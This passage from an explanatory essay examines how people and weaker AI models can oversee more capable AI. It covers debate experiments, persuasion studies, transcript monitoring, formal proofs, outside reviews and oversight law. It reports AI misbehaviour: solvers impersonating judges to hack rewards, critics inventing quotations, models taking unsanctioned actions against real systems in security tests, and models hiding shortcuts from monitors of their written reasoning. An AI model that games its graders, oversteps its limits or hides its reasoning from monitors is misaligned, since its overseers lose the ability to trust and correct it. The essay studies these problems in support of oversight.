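Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, a simple form of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong, but they also made people move about a third less towards the AI's answer overall. Recchia and colleagues found no significant evidence that this caution was better targeted at the AI's mistakes, so reading both sides may just have made people trust the AI less. Lower trust protects overseers from a bad adviser, but it also means they benefit less from a good one.

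Some participants detected the AI's errors by questioning it. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer by approaching the question in different ways. In another 20, the AI simply changed to the right answer during the conversation.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

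### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate. A majority vote would have been right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges would have made 45.8% of groups right before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure in the study. The improvement had a p-value of 0.028 with both voting methods, which differed by only two groups after the debate.

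Most of the benefit of voting follows from simple arithmetic. If each judge is right 58.6% of the time (the combined figure above) and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time. Voting could not have helped before the debate, because the average judge was then right slightly less than half the time.

Carro and colleagues' judges who discussed the debate with one another for three to ten minutes did not become measurably more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. In Salerno and colleagues' mock juries, by contrast, discussion helped people use a criticism they had heard in court. Carro and colleagues' judges may have had less to explain to one another, since the facts they had read about were easier to understand than a badly designed experiment.

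### Weaker AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers may want to use weaker AI models to oversee stronger ones. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change was not significant, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models already knew most of the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

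When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to reach a unanimous verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models and assigned different backgrounds improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions in which debate does help AI judges. One model solves a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic may agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings they tried of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

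In those three pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones, so it became better at telling them apart rather than more sceptical in general. Only the successful pairings had both a critic that was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and a judge that checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. For example, if a critic gives an input that should make a program fail, the judge can work through the program with that input.

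Five pairings are too few to prove that these conditions matter, especially as the successful pairings also used the most capable models. But the results suggest that anyone planning to rely on debate could first run a simple test of whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

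### Judge hacking

The debaters in these experiments were not trained on the judge's verdicts, but under the 2018 proposal they would be. A model would try many arguments and become more likely to use the ones that win. If the judge makes a systematic mistake, such as preferring longer answers, the model will learn to exploit it. Researchers call this judge hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task well.

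Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied debate training at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker, fixed model judged the results. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution in six of those votes, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

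They first trained the solver without a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points). More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer without ground truth would not know when accuracy had begun to fall, and therefore when to stop training.

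In early trials of debate, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them. But a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

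The training did not make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it only for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, and by the end it rarely conceded that one was right. Some of its objections were genuine and others were quibbles about wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more after training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests, because a trained critic has learned to make objections it can't support.

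### How persuasive AI systems are

AI models can now argue more persuasively than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

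Human debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, but when the researchers limited it to the message length and speed of a human debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

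The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to help an overseer who has to approve or reject an AI system's work straight after reading its case.

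These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, and most policy questions have no answer that a researcher can mark as correct. The conversations still suggest why length limits matter. Carro and colleagues gave each debater 300 words, about as much as Hackenburg and colleagues' AI put into one message. A judge facing dozens of claims from each side would find it much harder to work out which ones mattered.

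Style can still influence judges when an opponent argues the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetorical tactics designed to exploit known biases. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactics had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect.

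Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side went first in the same two every time, so those two may just have been easier. A theoretical paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), argues that a debater can also steer a judge with true evidence by choosing how to frame it, which catching lies would not prevent.

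### Why debate helped when opposing experts did not

Debate made people more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. In mock-jury studies, such as the one Levett followed up, an opposing expert mainly made jurors more sceptical of every expert. The two kinds of experiment gave people different tasks and measured different outcomes.

| | Opposing experts in mock trials | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
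| What people decide | How far to trust an expert, and the verdict | Which of two statements is true |
| What is wrong with the bad side | A flaw in its research methods | A false statement of fact |
| What the researchers know | Which research is flawed, but not the right verdict | The right answer |
| Effect of trusting both sides less | Hurts the side that needs its expert | Largely cancels out |

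The last row could explain part of the difference. Suppose someone's trust in the sound side is 60 out of 100 and in the flawed side 50, and hearing them argue lowers these scores to 40 and 30. If they have to choose between the two, they will still pick the sound side. But a juror who acquits only if their trust in the defence expert is above 50 will change their verdict when that trust falls from 60 to 40. General scepticism therefore shows up in a mock trial but hardly at all in a choice between two answers. Recchia and colleagues' participants could follow or ignore a single AI adviser, and arguments for both sides made them more cautious about it, much as a second expert made jurors more cautious about the first.

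Scepticism alone would not have corrected anyone's answers, so Carro and colleagues' judges must also have learned something from the debates. The subject matter probably made that easier. A debater who mentions Concorde has almost settled whether supersonic airliners existed, even for a judge who knows nothing about aviation. As in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, the judge can see why the fact matters. An expert who tells jurors that a study has a confound has also revealed a fact, but the jurors may not see why it should change their minds.

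The detective stories support this explanation. Both debaters had the same evidence and could not invent more, so the judges mostly had to compare interpretations. The judges were right only about 52% of the time, assuming the two speaking orders were about equally common. Those who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Better judges may have been more likely to mention physical evidence. The researchers had also deliberately chosen innocent suspects whom many readers found suspicious.

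The debaters were also evenly matched, since two copies of the same model should be about equally polished and have the same credentials. Levy's worry that a polished debater would outshine a genuine expert therefore applies less here than in a trial, where one side may be able to afford a much better witness.

A direct comparison of AI debaters and opposing experts would give both the same task. Researchers could plant a confound in half of a set of studies, have AI debaters argue over whether each study supports its conclusion, and ask the judges to rate how much they trust each one. If debate lowered the judges' trust in the flawed studies but not in the sound ones, it would have helped them tell the two apart, which opposing experts failed to do for mock jurors.

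## How far the comparison with superhuman AI holds

Researchers in the debate experiments could score their judges because they already knew the right answers. A superhuman AI system, meaning one that outperforms the best human specialists in its field, may give answers that nobody can check. This problem has no real equivalent in the professions, where Rosenthal, for example, could find five specialists to value each client's claim. But an overseer can do things with an AI system that no medical board can do with a doctor.

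### Running the same case many times

Overseers can give an AI model the same task repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts, which a board can't do with a surgeon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did something close to this in 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of the runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

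This would probably not have shown up in a single run, which has a 79% chance of going smoothly at a rate of nine in 43 (21%). The chance that ten runs all go smoothly is only about 10% (0.79¹⁰).

Reruns are much weaker evidence that a problem is absent. If *n* runs all go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that could remain | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
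|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% | 67,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

These figures apply to real use only if the test resembles it. The actors Moorhead and colleagues sent to legal advisers were useful because the advisers believed they were clients. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

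Developers can also plant errors in a model's work, as researchers did in mock trials, and count how many a reviewer catches. Mixing in sound work lets them measure the false-alarm rate too. A medical board would have to fabricate patients and files to do the same. But people can plant only mistakes they understand, so with superhuman systems, a reviewer's score on planted errors may be a poor guide to how the reviewer handles mistakes that no human would have thought of.

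### Complete records that nobody has time to read

A developer can store everything a model reads and writes, whereas New York's police officers could leave their cameras off. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

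Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing set in August, only because they were preparing files for outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By then, a complete record of the fourth incident had existed for about seven months.

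Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. By comparison, New York's police board struggles with about 5,500 complaints a year. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 working years.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but one that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The four may also have been easier to find than others, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

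Having Claude check Claude adds another risk, because a model may miss the same things in a transcript that it would miss in its own work. Suppose a reviewing model catches 90% of serious incidents. Adding an equally good reviewer whose mistakes were independent would raise the total to 99%, but adding another copy of the first might leave it at 90%. Human reviewers share blind spots too, though two doctors have at least learned from different patients and teachers.

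### A proof that a computer checks

Some AI work comes with evidence that doesn't depend on trusting anyone's judgement. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

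OpenAI supplied the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument, and a small program checks that each step follows from the accepted axioms or earlier steps. Someone who knows no physics can run the program, and a persuasive but invalid argument will fail.

But the program checks only the theorem as written, which may not be the one people care about. Suppose a company claims that its software sorts any list of numbers, and proves that the output is always in ascending order. Software that deletes the whole list would pass, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The theorem should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The check can't reveal this omission, because the proof of the weaker theorem is valid.

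Something similar but less drastic happened with Yang–Mills. OpenAI gave its proof to an outside committee of five experts. The chair, David Gross, had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem that the proof partly solves. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

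The committee therefore spent early November comparing the definitions and the statement of the problem with the standard ones, as Douglas and colleagues reported at the time. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction rests on. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not who thought of it first. Checking that takes people who know the literature, and other readers would not notice the missing credit.

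The formal version was also quicker to assess. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians were pressing the committee to publish, and that 1,147 pages would have to wait until after the computer-checked version. On 25 November the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still thought a short delay for checking was valuable, but accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it.

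OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is another case in which the announcement went further than the proof. OpenAI told reporters that a model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the company narrowed that claim in the paper and Lean code it later published, and said it would not claim the prize.

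Formal proof lets experts skip checking thousands of steps and concentrate on what the theorem means. This would work even if no human could follow the steps. But someone still has to understand the theorem's statement, and most tasks people give AI systems have no formal statement. For example, nobody can write a theorem that settles whether a patient should have surgery or whether a company should release a model.

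### When there is no second specialist

Medical boards ask another doctor about technical questions, and the Yang–Mills committee could judge OpenAI's theorem because its members knew the subject as well as anyone. If an AI system understands a field better than everyone in it, an overseer can no longer get a reliable second opinion from a person.

Another AI system could give a second opinion, but the overseer then has Goldman's problem of deciding how much its agreement is worth. A copy of the same model is like a disciple who believes whatever the teacher believes, so its agreement adds little evidence. A model from a rival company is more independent, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text and picked up the same errors. Debate between models gives the judge reasons as well as answers, but the experiments so far have used questions that humans could answer.

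Judging by track record carries over better to AI. Goldman's astronomer could earn a novice's trust by predicting eclipses, and an AI system could earn it by making forecasts that anyone can later check. Overseers could also run better controlled tests on AI systems than they can on professionals. A hospital group could randomly assign suitable cases to two AI systems, or to an AI system and the usual doctors. Its managers could then compare how the patients fared without having to understand how the treatments were chosen.

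Like the death statistics that could have exposed Shipman, such a comparison can reveal harm only after it has happened. It is useful for frequent mistakes with limited consequences, but not for mistakes so serious that they must not happen even once, or for harm that takes decades to appear.

### Penalties and written reasoning

Professional discipline works partly by threat. The villages Olken studied had less money missing when they knew an audit was coming, and a doctor who might lose a licence has a strong reason to be careful. An AI model has no licence, income or pension to lose. Withdrawing a dangerous model protects the public, but it may not deter the next model the way striking off one doctor may deter other doctors.

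Developers can change a model's behaviour directly by training it, and the correction applies to every copy, whereas a medical board that orders retraining improves one doctor at most. But training reinforces whatever behaviour scores highly, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers read these steps for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The steps are useful evidence because a model working on a hard problem often needs to write things down. But the record is imperfect, because the model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

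Suppose a model takes improper shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then penalises any mention of a shortcut. After more training, the model still takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks but mentions only 10 of them.

A model in that position can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it in the text. If the model uses the shortcut without mentioning it, it still gets whatever reward the shortcut brings, so training can easily favour concealment. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would think the penalty had removed two-thirds of them. The developer would see the concealment only if it had another way to identify unmentioned shortcuts.

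Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the amount as "quite a lot". In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Outside review of AI developers

Fines, lawsuits and lost business can still deter the companies that build the models if outsiders can find out what the companies are doing. METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed attempts to find out so far. The reviewers are specialists, but the public and most politicians are non-experts who have to rely on them.

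In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks.

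Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A hospital might similarly call a surgeon safe because the surgeon does only minor operations, but that judgment would not apply to heart surgery. The low-risk rating could become out of date as soon as Anthropic built a more capable model.

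Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is almost no evidence of low risk if the method would give the same result when the risk was high.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. Withheld information is less likely to be unfavourable when a company has other reasons for secrecy. Anthropic might withhold an example because it is embarrassing, or because it would help a competitor or a hacker.

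METR had much more access for its next reviews, published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Earlier in the year, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR had found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low.

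The reviewer's better access did not extend to outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but outsiders could not check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence. They had to trust METR much as a juror trusts an expert, although METR had nothing to gain from reaching a particular conclusion.

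METR was only partly independent of Anthropic when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1. The agreement was unpaid, so METR had no fee to lose, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. New York's police board similarly depends on the police for footage.

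Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that access is only part of the problem. Financial auditors and Olken's engineers knew what they were measuring. But AI companies rarely make precise claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled method for measuring it. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This is a strong argument for a field this young. Accountants can certify a company's books in private because their profession agreed long ago on what correct books look like.

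### Whether the law should require human oversight

Some laws require people to oversee AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

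The case for such duties rests partly on what non-experts do well. A loan officer who cannot evaluate a credit model can still notice that it has confused two applicants with the same name. A named person with the power to stop the system also gives the applicant somebody to appeal to. A provider that must make oversight possible has to build in controls and explanations that it might otherwise leave out to save money.

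Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies make matters worse by making faulty systems seem legitimate. The person who approved a bad decision may also be blamed for an error that almost anyone would have missed.

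An overseer can reduce accuracy. Suppose the overseer corrects 40% of a system's wrong answers but also replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy with the overseer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0% |
| 90% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

The overseer has the same skill in every row, but helps only the weakest system. If the system is right with probability *a*, and *h* and *f* are the overseer's hit and false-alarm rates, oversight improves accuracy only when

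(1 − *a*) × *h* > *a* × *f*

To do better than always accepting the answers of a system that is right 95% of the time, overseers must reject its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which they reject its right ones. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people working with an AI adviser already scored slightly below what they would have got by always accepting its answers.

This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally serious. If wrongly blocking an action delays work by an hour and wrongly approving one could shut down a power grid, an overseer who blocks many harmless actions to stop one disaster is well worth having. The argument for a legal duty is therefore strongest for actions that are rare, serious and hard to reverse, and weakest for thousands of routine decisions that a person would approve without reading.

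A duty of oversight would also be more useful if someone tested whether overseers could fulfil it. A regulator could require a bank to plant known errors in the decisions its loan officers review, then report how many errors they caught and how many sound decisions they overturned. A loan officer who catches almost none of the planted errors is not overseeing effectively, even if they are certified as trained. Article 14 would still leave out much of what METR examined, because it covers high-risk systems put to particular uses and may not cover a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research.
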